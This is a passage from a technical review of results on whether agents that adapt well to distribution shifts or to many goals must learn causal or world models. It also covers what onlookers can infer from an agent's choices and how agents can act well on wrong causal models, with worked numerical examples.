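This is consistent with Richens and Everitt, whose agent may change its policy with each announced shift. If the firm knew t, its best prediction would be 2W − t, with an error of 3 under every shift. Average advertising and the firm's average prediction would both rise by the same amount as t, so in this linear example an onlooker could calculate the causal effect exactly, even if t never exceeded 0.1. If the firm doesn't know t, its predictions reach the causal slope only when the shifts are unlimited.

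### Behaviour seen in a few environments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an onlooker can infer from watching an agent in only one or a few environments. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in those environments. They call such an agent grounded. They also assume that the onlooker sees outcomes as well as decisions, and that the agent has tried every decision at least occasionally.

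In the clinic, suppose an onlooker has complete records from the unshifted environment and wants to predict what the doctor will do under do(X=0). Half the patients already lack X, so the intervention doesn't affect them. They contribute −0.16 + 0.06 = −0.10 to the gain from treating. The other half would lose X, and the records don't show how many of them would then have Y, so they could contribute anything from −0.20 to 0.30. The doctor's estimate of the total gain could therefore be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.20. That range includes both the true network's −0.20 and the reversed network's 0.05, so the onlooker can't tell whether the doctor will treat.

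An onlooker can rule out a decision only when its known disadvantage is larger than any advantage it could have in the unseen cases. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition and illustrate it with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Suppose 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so treatment 1 has a known advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole population. If a second drug gave everyone that reading, the other 60% of patients could respond to the treatments in any way. Treatment 1 could then be anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

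If 90% of patients had had the reading from the start, with the same success rates, the known advantage would have been 45 points and the uncertainty only 10, so the onlooker could have been sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when the onlooker knows less. The table gives each treatment's lowest possible advantage in the AI's model, on a scale from −1 to 1. A number above zero would rule out the other treatment.

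| What the onlooker can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the observed environment exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The model is within 0.1 of the truth in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy, satisfied in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| After an otherwise unknown shift, 90% of patients have the reading | −0.55 | −1 |
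| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent knows which variables a shift affects but not how it affects them, the onlooker cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have from the original environment.

Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible models. If one of those environments is the clinic under do(X=0), the uncertainty about that shift disappears. Bellot and colleagues therefore describe the range that remains after one environment, and Richens and Everitt describe the single model that remains after all of them.

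An observer cannot infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the environment where the observer watches it. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never tell from an AI's behaviour whether it believes it would have achieved the same result for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group. The behaviour is always consistent with the AI believing that the group makes no difference, and also with it believing that the difference is large. Behaviour does put limits on how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause compared with some default.

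### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | What it rules out | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy depends on the environment | Decisions that are always best, and agents that see everything they need | Nothing in the first case; in the second, masking can restore the result |
| The onlooker can mask observations | Agents that cannot do without an observation that also affects utility | The full result, if every observation affects utility only through the decision |
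| No exact coincidences | Variables that add the same utility whatever the agent decides | The part of the network that can change the decision |
| Known utility function | Confusing the agent's goals with its beliefs | With two decisions, an optimal agent and every mixture, probably the full result |
| Complete list of variables | Hidden common causes | In the gene example, the effects of setting X or Y, but not how often they occur together |
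| Low regret under every mixture of local interventions | Agents that cope with only some shifts | Anything from the whole network to a wide range of possible models |
| The agent knows which shift has occurred | Agents that must detect shifts for themselves | The full result for any agent that still has low regret, which may be impossible |
| Decisions leave the world unchanged | Most control problems | The extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan |

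## Does the result hold when actions change the world or the state is hidden?

In the clinic, treatment changes how patients fare but not whether they have X or Y. Most actions have wider effects. A driver who changes lanes alters the traffic, and a factory robot moves the parts it will need later. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that in these tasks too, called mediated tasks because actions change the environment, an agent that adapts optimally to every shift must have learned the causal model.

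### What mediation breaks

The original proof compares two decisions that face the same patients. Under do(X=0), the gain from treating is p − 0.4, where p is the share of patients with Y, so one indifference point is enough to find the one unknown. Now suppose that treatment can also change whether a patient has Y. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares with Y among treated and untreated patients. With the same utility table, the gain is

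0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀ − 0.4.

If the doctor's indifference point shows that the gain is −0.2, treatment could have no effect on Y, with 20% of patients having Y either way, or it could cut Y from 60% to 10%. Flipping Y doesn't help, because the gain still depends on the same sum, 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of Y with and without treatment. Forcing Y to a value removes the effect of treatment on Y, so no mixture of local interventions can distinguish the two cases.

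In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan avoid this problem by assuming that the onlooker already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and their probability tables. The example suggests that some assumption like this is unavoidable, at least for yes-or-no variables. But the assumption weakens the result, because the onlooker has to know the immediate effects of the agent's actions in advance, and these are an important part of any causal model.

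The onlooker can still recover the rest of the network. If they fix the variables that the decision directly affects, the decision can't influence anything further along, so the task is effectively unmediated. If one of those variables lies between an unknown cause and utility, they don't fix it and instead use its known table in the calculation. The algorithm otherwise works much as before.

In Ceriscioli and Mohan's single-agent example, the decision D affects a variable B, and the onlooker wants to know whether B affects another variable, A. Utility is 1 if D equals A and 0 otherwise. Under do(B=0), A is 0 in 70% of cases, so an optimal agent chooses D = 0. The onlooker mixes this shift with do(A=1), under which D = 1 is right, giving do(B=0) weight q. Choosing 0 then succeeds with probability 0.7q and choosing 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q, so the agent switches at q = 5/7. From this value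 of q, the usual formula recovers the 70% probability that A is 0. Under do(B=1), the same procedure gives a probability of 10%. Since the probability changes with B, B is a cause of A. This example is a calculation with an ideal agent, not an experiment.

Prior causal knowledge can greatly reduce the number of settings the onlooker needs. For example, if the onlooker already knows the two parents of one of 20 yes-or-no variables, the four settings of those parents should be enough to fill in that variable's table, instead of all 524,288 settings of the other 19 variables.

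### A stricter condition on utility

Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate mediation with an AI that controls a garden sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. Suppose, for example, that wet grass adds 1 to utility, using the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and rain or sprinkling is always enough to wet the grass. In a month when it rains on 40% of days, sprinkling yields 0.7 and not sprinkling yields 0.4 on average, so sprinkling is better by 0.3. If someone else wets the grass, sprinkling is worse by 0.3. The agent therefore switches between sprinkling and not sprinkling when there is a 50% chance that someone else wets the grass, and the onlooker can work out the chance of rain from that switching point.

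In a month when it rains on 90% of days, sprinkling lowers utility by 0.2 on average, so the agent leaves the sprinkler off. The onlooker needs a reference intervention that makes sprinkling worthwhile, but whether they set the grass to wet or dry, using the sprinkler only lowers utility. The algorithm excludes tasks like this one because it requires that no decision be best for every setting of the other direct causes of utility. In unmediated tasks this is equivalent to requiring that the best policy depend on the environment, but in mediated tasks it is stricter.

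It also seems stricter than necessary. The onlooker could stop the rain and leave the grass alone. Sprinkling would then gain 0.7, which the onlooker can calculate from the known table for the grass. The agent would then switch at a weight of 7/9.

### Other agents and repeated decisions

When several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the network. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) give an example with two agents, where the second sees a variable Z before deciding. The onlooker gives the second agent a fixed policy that depends on Z, treats its decision as an ordinary variable, and uses the first agent's choices to find the causes of another variable, Y. Changing Z makes no difference to Y whether X is set to 0 or 1, but changing X does, so X is a parent of Y and Z is not. Ceriscioli and Mohan conclude that Z is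 irrelevant to the task, which helps in choosing a policy for the second agent.

For repeated decisions, the onlooker considers two consecutive steps and treats the earlier decision as an ordinary variable with a fixed policy. The onlooker then infers from the later decision how the earlier one changed the state, and so recovers the transition function as well as the causal arrows within each step. This no longer requires knowing in advance what an action does to the next state, only what it does within its own step.

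This requires the later decision to be optimal for that step's utility alone, but an agent that plans ahead would often give up some immediate utility. It also requires the environment's rules to stay the same over time. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, irrigation appears to have no effect on soil moisture if both steps fall in the rainy season.

All these results are for optimal agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to agents with limited regret as work in progress. The gain is still linear in the mixing weight, so if the onlooker's starting tables are exact, the error should again be proportional to regret when regret is small.

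### Many goals instead of many shifts

Richens and colleagues also let actions change the world, but they keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each specifying states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's **depth**, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot might succeed either by completing a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

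For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 50% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Suppose an onlooker wants to know the probability P that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. They give the robot an either-or goal:

- turn left first, then push the door N times and have it open at most k times; or
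- turn right first, then push the door N times and have it open more than k times.

The first turn shows which alternative the robot has chosen. The robot can always return to the door for another push, and there is no deadline, so its chance of success depends only on P. An optimal robot picks the more likely alternative.

If P is 0.3 and N is 10, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. So the robot turns right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more, and the onlooker estimates P as 3/10. Each push requires two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, and the first turn adds another, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21.

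Like the mixing weight q in the clinic, the number k lets the onlooker compare an unknown probability with a graded scale. But k must be a whole number, whereas q can take any value between 0 and 1, so the robot would have made the same choices for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. Even an optimal agent therefore reveals only an approximate model if its goals have limited depth.

In general, the error satisfies

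|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.033 for goals of depth 501. Perfect performance would lower the bound at depth 51 only to 0.100, which is also the bound for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 501. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

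In this setting, the model does not converge to the truth as δ goes to zero unless the goals also get deeper. If the goals do get deeper, the model converges even if δ stays fixed at any value below 1. The proof needs only about n either-or goals for each transition, not every possible goal.

### One-step agents

The bound is uninformative at a depth of one, and a second theorem shows why. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy can't be used to infer limits on any individual transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for all of those goals.

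For example, suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either one is optimal, whether that chance is 10% or 90%. If one button is more likely to work, the agent's choice can show which one, but not how likely either is to work.

The doctor in the clinic also makes one-step decisions, yet the onlooker can infer a whole causal network from them by mixing each unknown shift with a known one. This mixing provides a scale for measuring the gain. Without it, a one-step agent's choices reveal only rankings.

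### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results from any state. Each agent learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and then planned with it. The procedure estimated the probabilities of the results from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error in these estimates over ten agents for each amount of experience.

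| Maximum goal depth in the queries | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Queries deeper than about 50 hardly reduced the error, which suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the agents' own models. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an outcome has a probability of 20%, an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 3 percentage points.

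Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average loss was at most 0.04. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of that depth. This matches the theorem's rate, although every agent failed some goals completely and so didn't meet the theorem's condition.

An agent can fail almost completely on such a goal even if its model is nearly right. In the simplified procedure, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose an action works 52% of the time and the agent thinks it works 48% of the time, an error of 0.04. Given a choice between 100 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, it chooses the failures, which are about 3,000 times less likely, so its relative loss is almost total.

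Since these agents had explicit models, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices, but not that agents built without a model would learn one.

### Why goals require less causal knowledge than shifts

An agent needs only the transition function to be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment, because it can use that function to plan for any of them. The clinic's reversed network matches the transition function exactly, so a doctor who relied on it could pursue any goal about future patients as well as anyone, but would still make mistakes under do(X=0).

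Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

A transition function contains some causal knowledge because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. If the doctor could remove X from the next patient, the transition function would include the resulting chance of Y, which is 20% in the true network and 45% in the reversed one. Suitable goals would then reveal which way the arrow points. Many goals are therefore less informative than many shifts when the shifts can change things that the agent's actions can't. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their goals require.

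### Agents that choose at random

Their theorem covers only deterministic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise, if δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing.

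The onlooker looks for the value of k at which the agent's more probable choice changes. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)) and N attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for agents that don't randomise. Randomising weakens the guarantee, but the error still goes to zero as the goals get deeper.

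Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Instead of counting successes, the onlooker offers a choice between r successes in a row, which have probability Pʳ, and s failures in a row, which have probability (1 − P)ˢ. For the sticky door, with P = 0.3 and s = 10, an optimal robot prefers the successes when r is 1 or 2, and the failures when r is 3. The onlooker can infer from these choices that P is between about 0.245 and 0.302.

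With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, even for a fixed δ below 1/2. One extra success multiplies the chance of the run by 0.3, so an agent whose δ is 0.1 can rarely get the order wrong. But for this guarantee to hold, the agent must choose correctly between alternatives that almost never happen. For example, the chance of 100 failures in a row at the door is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Such runs are too rare for anyone to check the agent's choices by counting how often it succeeds.

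### Good performance on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces the requirement on every goal with one on average performance, and also allows agents to randomise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse one 10% of the time succeeds with probability 0.74, a relative loss of 7.5%. In general, if the better alternative has probability ½ + m and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

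δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

An agent with low regret therefore rarely makes the wrong choice when the odds clearly favor one option. Wrong choices near even odds add little regret, so they are less informative.

Adding up the agent's choices over all values of k gives an estimate of each transition probability. With N attempts and an average regret of δ̄, the average error is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c

plus a term of order 1/N, where t and c depend on how lopsided a bet must be to count as clear. If the better alternative must have a probability of at least 75%, then t = 1.73 and c = 0.67. With 250 attempts and an average regret of 0.05, the two terms come to about 0.18.

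Deeper goals shrink the first term but not the second. An agent could know nothing about one transition in twenty and still have an average regret of at most 0.05, no matter how deep the goals are. The average error goes to zero only if the goals get deeper and the average regret goes to zero.

### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of the state. Cifuentes shows that the error bound for randomising agents still holds, provided the goals refer to the true states. Oddly, the bound applies even to an agent that can't see anything.

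Suppose the robot is blind and the goal again concerns the sticky door. Because there is no deadline, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door N times. It needs knowledge only for the first turn, where it must choose the likelier alternative. It may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that penalising delay could make the result fail, and that the result does fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. For instance, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the hidden transitions.

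Nayebi asks what an agent must know about the observable consequences of its actions. The agent bets on whether it will observe a given outcome after a given sequence of actions. If its average regret is low, it must usually choose correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely.

The agent may also need to remember the past. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an outcome has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent that treats the two histories alike must have an average regret of at least 0.375 when it bets on whether that outcome occurs.

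Simple bets still don't determine the probabilities. Whether a light has a 60% or a 90% chance of coming on, an optimal agent bets that it will. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that two environments, each with four hidden states, can have the same optimal bet on every test even though some of their probabilities differ.

Again, the onlooker needs a scale. They can offer the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and a lottery with a known chance of winning, λ, and see where the agent switches as λ rises. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most

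2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten values of λ and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. As the average regret falls, this bound improves only with the square root of the regret. An agent that switches 0.1 too late chooses wrongly for a tenth of the values of λ and loses about 0.05 each time, so its average loss is about 0.005. Limiting the regret of every choice would be more informative, because it would directly rule out the largest of these mistakes.

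These methods recover predictions about observations, not the hidden process behind them. Different hidden rules can produce the same observations, and bets on those observations can't distinguish the rules. In the clinic, the onlooker recovers two hidden conditions because the descriptions of the shifts refer to them, and Cifuentes recovers hidden transitions because the goals refer to them. Tasks described only in terms of observations don't give this access to the hidden process.

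Recovering a model of observations also requires a way to return to the same situation and ask different questions. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the onlooker can restart the environment and recreate earlier histories. They show that an agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of how its observations evolve. Accepting approximately matching situations adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the number of restarts needed.

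### How much one policy reveals

Most agents have neither many shifts nor many goals to cope with. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an onlooker learns from the optimal policy for a single reward function, in an environment where the agent sees the full state. The onlooker begins by treating all possible transition functions as equally likely. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, the policy provides exactly

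|S| × log₂|A| bits

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent maximises total, discounted or average reward.

The proof is based on counting policies. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in some of the states turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but 1 in 5²⁰ of the possible environments, which provides about 46 bits of information about the environment.

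There are only 5²⁰ policies of this kind, so one policy can provide at most about 46 bits. The transition function of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, which leaves about a fortieth of a bit for each. We can learn from the policy only how actions compare, much as treating everyone in the unshifted clinic shows only that treatment is worthwhile on average.

The exact figure depends on the onlooker having no prior reason to expect one action to work better than another. If they already knew that going forward usually brings a robot closer to its goal, they would learn less from seeing it go forward.

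### The results compared

In the table, n is the depth of the goals.

| Result | Setting | Agent | What the onlooker recovers | Error | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Unmediated task, many shifts | Regret of at most δ under every shift | Network of the ancestors of utility | Zero if δ = 0; proportional to δ when δ is small | Yes |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Mediated task, many shifts | Optimal | The network, given the tables of the variables the decision directly affects | Zero; no rate for imperfect agents | Yes |
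| Richens and colleagues | Visible state, many goals | No randomness; relative loss of at most δ on every goal | Transition function | Order 1/√n for fixed δ; δ/√n + 1/n for small δ | Effects of actions only |
| Cifuentes, randomising agents | Visible state, or hidden state with goals about true states | Relative loss of at most δ < 1/2 on every goal | Transition function | Order 1/√n | Effects of actions only |
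| Cifuentes, simpler goals | Visible state, two alternatives per goal | No randomness; relative loss of at most δ < 1/2 | Transition function | Order log n / n | Effects of actions only |
| *What Capable Agents Must Know*, visible state | Many goals | Average regret of δ̄; may randomise | Transition function, on average | Order 1/√n, plus a term proportional to δ̄ | Effects of actions only |
| *What Capable Agents Must Know*, hidden state | Bets against K known lotteries | Average regret of δ̄; may randomise | Probabilities of future observations | Root mean square of at most √(2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)) | Effects of actions on observations |
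| Goyal and Yadav | Hidden state, with restarts | Optimal for a rich class of goals | How observations evolve | Small and bounded if restarts are imperfect | Effects of actions on observations |
| Harwood and colleagues | Visible state, one reward function | Optimal, no randomness | log₂(number of actions) bits per state | Not applicable | Comparisons between actions only |

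## Can an agent act optimally, or stop learning, while its causal model is wrong?

An agent can be optimal for its current environment, under every shift, or according to its own beliefs. The convergence theorem of Richens and Everitt applies only to agents that do well under every shift.

The doctor with the reversed network always treats everyone, which is the best policy in the unshifted clinic but not under do(X=0). According to the doctor's own beliefs, the policy is optimal in both cases. Any agent that calculates correctly from a wrong model is optimal by its own beliefs, even if the actual results are bad.

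### Models that only have to support good decisions

Some researchers deliberately build agents with incomplete models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what matters for its planning. Planning algorithms often estimate how good a policy π is by repeating a one-step update,

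T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where v is a function that gives each state a value, r is the immediate reward, A is the action the policy chooses in state s, S′ is the next state, and γ discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if this update always gives the same result in both.

Requiring a model to match the true one for more policies or on more functions leaves fewer equivalent models. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If a model must match the true one for all policies on ten linearly independent functions, at most 1,000 of these probabilities remain free. With 20 such functions, only the true transition probabilities are left.

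In practice an agent needs much less than this. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many different models can meet this requirement for every possible policy, and planning with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. For example, a model of a video game can be completely wrong about how the background scenery changes if the scenery never affects the score. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, in effect learns a model of this kind.

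The doctor's model in the clinic example could contain a more serious error. Suppose the doctor believes that 40% of patients have neither condition, 53.75% have only Y, 6.25% have only X, and nobody has both, when in fact 35% have both. This model still gives treating everyone a value of 0.43 and treating no one a value of 0.28, as the true network does. The doctor will therefore make the right choice in the unshifted clinic and see the average results they expect.

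The error matters as soon as the environment or the task changes. Under do(X=0), a doctor who uses this model and thinks X affects Y would expect 57% of patients to have Y, and would wrongly keep treating. The surgeon whose operation helps only patients who have X but not Y would expect about 6% of patients to be suitable, when the correct figure is 15%.

### Fitting a wrong graph to correct data

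An agent can also have a wrong model because it misunderstands what causes what. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, studies a decision maker who has accurate long-run data but a fixed, possibly wrong, causal graph G. The decision maker takes each variable's table from the data and multiplies the tables together:

P_G(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of i in G).

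Every frequency that goes into this formula is correct, so any error in the result comes from the graph.

The reversed network exactly reproduces the clinic's records because it implies the same independencies as the true one. According to the 2026 review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, only these independencies matter for predictions based on observation. A graph that implies the wrong independencies can still give the right average forecasts. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2016), Spiegler proves that an agent's forecasts are never systematically biased if and only if its graph is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are linked by an arrow.

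Suppose patients have a fever exactly when they have both X and Y, and 35% of patients have both. X occurs in 50% of patients and Y in 45%, so a doctor who thinks that X and Y are unrelated causes of fever multiplies the two rates and expects 22.5% of patients to have a fever. Adding an arrow between X and Y to the doctor's causal model corrects the forecast, even if the arrow points the wrong way.

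Decisions are more complicated because they can change the data. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, gives an example in which people forecast inflation after seeing how fast the money supply is growing. Let θ be money growth, x inflation, a the forecast and y employment, all measured as differences from their averages. In the simplest case,

x = θ + ε and y = x − λa + η,

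where ε and η are independent noise. Inflation raises employment, but λ measures how far expecting the inflation cancels this effect. The best forecast is a = θ.

Now suppose people have the causation backwards and think employment is an independent cause of inflation. After fitting this model to correct data, they forecast

a = θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ)),

where τ is the variance of ε divided by the variance of η. The table shows how much their forecast rises when θ rises by 1.

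| How far expectations cancel the effect (λ) | τ = 0.25 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Completely (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People respond too little to money growth because they attribute some of its effect on inflation to employment, and then average over employment as if the two were unrelated. A large τ makes this worse, since employment then predicts inflation better than money growth does. But if λ is 1, the forecasters' own behaviour removes the correlation between employment and money growth. Employment then depends only on the forecast error and noise, so the mistake does no harm.

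Spiegler finds another case in which a wrong causal model does no harm. Suppose a teenager's mental health affects how much time they spend online, but a parent believes that time online affects mental health. If the parent correctly understands how their own restrictions affect time online, they choose the same restrictions as a parent with the true model. Both results assume normally distributed variables and a quadratic loss, and Spiegler warns that the same misunderstandings would be more harmful in other settings.

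A decision maker's behaviour can also sustain an error in their causal model. In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017), Spiegler calls one such case the dieter's dilemma. Suppose half of all people are healthy whatever they do, and a blood test is abnormal only for people who are unhealthy and don't take a certain supplement. The supplement corrects the test result without improving anyone's health, but people believe that a normal result causes good health.

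If nobody takes the supplement, everyone with a normal result is healthy. Since the supplement guarantees a normal result, it seems to raise the chance of being healthy from 50% to 100%. If a share s of people take it, some of those with normal results are unhealthy, and the apparent benefit falls to 0.5/(1 + s). Suppose the supplement is worth taking only if the benefit is at least 40 percentage points. The apparent benefit is 40 points when a quarter of people take it, so their behaviour and beliefs are consistent. Spiegler calls such a state a personal equilibrium. However many records they collect, a quarter of people will go on taking a useless supplement.

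### Predicting only what one's own behaviour can bring about

A model can also be accurate for everything an agent does but leave out most of what the agent could do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that covers every possible sequence of actions with one that covers only the sequences a particular agent might carry out.

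In their example, a hidden variable is either 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss and another holds it in place, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are right 90% of the time, one reading of 1 makes the agent 90% sure the variable is 1, a second makes it 98.8% sure, and a third makes it 99.9% sure. Each level of confidence implies a different prediction for the next reading. A model that covers any number of consecutive holds therefore needs infinitely many states.

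Baltieri and colleagues show that a model with six states is enough if the agent always resets the variable after one or two holds. Five of the states represent situations the agent can get into, and the sixth represents any sequence of actions the agent would never carry out.

The small model predicts the agent's own future perfectly. But it contains nothing about longer holds, so the agent couldn't use it to tell whether holding longer would be better.

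### Giving up on the better option

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price will eventually find out. He compared the seller to a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each choice brings in money, but gives information only about the option chosen. Rothschild showed that even a seller who optimally balances learning and earning may never learn how demand depends on price. Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended this finding to more general sets of choices.

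For example, suppose a doctor can give each patient one of two drugs. The old drug cures 50% of patients. The new one cures either 80% or 20%, and the doctor initially considers these equally likely. The doctor values curing each patient 10% less than curing the one before.

1. The new drug fails on the first patient. A failure is four times as likely if the drug is bad, so the probability that it is good falls to 20%.
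2. The doctor now expects the new drug to cure only 32% of patients, but it is still worth another try, because a cure might lead to many more. With this discount rate, trying again is worthwhile as long as the probability that the drug is good exceeds 16%.
3. The drug fails again, and the probability falls to 5.9%. The doctor goes back to the old drug.

The doctor learns nothing about the new drug from using the old one, so the probability stays at 5.9% and the doctor never tries the new drug again. If the new drug is the better one, there is a 1 in 16 chance that its failures will at some point outnumber its cures by two and the doctor will abandon it for good.

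This doctor considered the true model from the start, updated correctly on every result, and planned ahead optimally. More patience makes giving up on a good drug less likely but doesn't rule it out. A doctor who discounts by only 1% per patient gives up when the probability that the drug is good falls below about 2%. That takes three more failures than cures, and a good drug still has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching that point.

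An agent can also keep collecting data and learn nothing from it. Suppose a seller thinks that average weekly sales at price p are equally likely to be 12 − p or 20 − 3p. The seller expects sales of 16 − 2p, so the price that maximises this week's expected revenue is 4. Average sales at that price are 8 in both cases, so the results never change the seller's beliefs. Yet the best price is 6 in the first case and about 3.33 in the second. A patient enough seller would try another price, but one who cares only about the current week's revenue would keep charging 4 forever.

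### Settling on the least bad model

The doctor and the seller at least had the truth among the possibilities they considered. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners who do not. Suppose a learner takes action x with probability σ(x). They measure how badly a model θ fits the resulting data by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))],

where Q gives the true probability of each outcome y and Q_θ gives the model's. This is a weighted form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

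In a **Berk-Nash equilibrium**, the learner believes only in the models with the smallest K and behaves optimally given those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. Behaviour affects which model fits best because σ appears in the formula. Actions the learner never takes have no weight, so it can be wrong about them without worsening the fit.

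In one of their examples, a firm can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The firm believes that sales follow the line a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line has a = 42 and b = 4, so the firm has ruled it out in advance. The table gives the revenue that the firm's best-fitting model predicts.

| What the firm does | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Price the firm then prefers |
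|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always charges 10 | 54 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| (True average revenue) | 68 | 20 | 2 |

If the firm always charges one price, its best-fitting model makes the other price look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 about once every 36 periods and 2 the rest of the time. So the firm keeps experimenting but never learns that it should always charge 2.

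In another of their examples, a wrong model leads to the right action. Suppose the tax on an income of z is z²/200, so higher incomes are taxed at higher rates. A worker who makes an effort of x earns x on average, at a personal cost of x²/200. The best effort is 50, at which the worker keeps half of any extra income. Suppose the worker wrongly believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. The slope of the straight line that best fits the worker's tax bills equals the true tax rate on extra income at the worker's own income, so the worker still chooses 50. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income chooses about 67.

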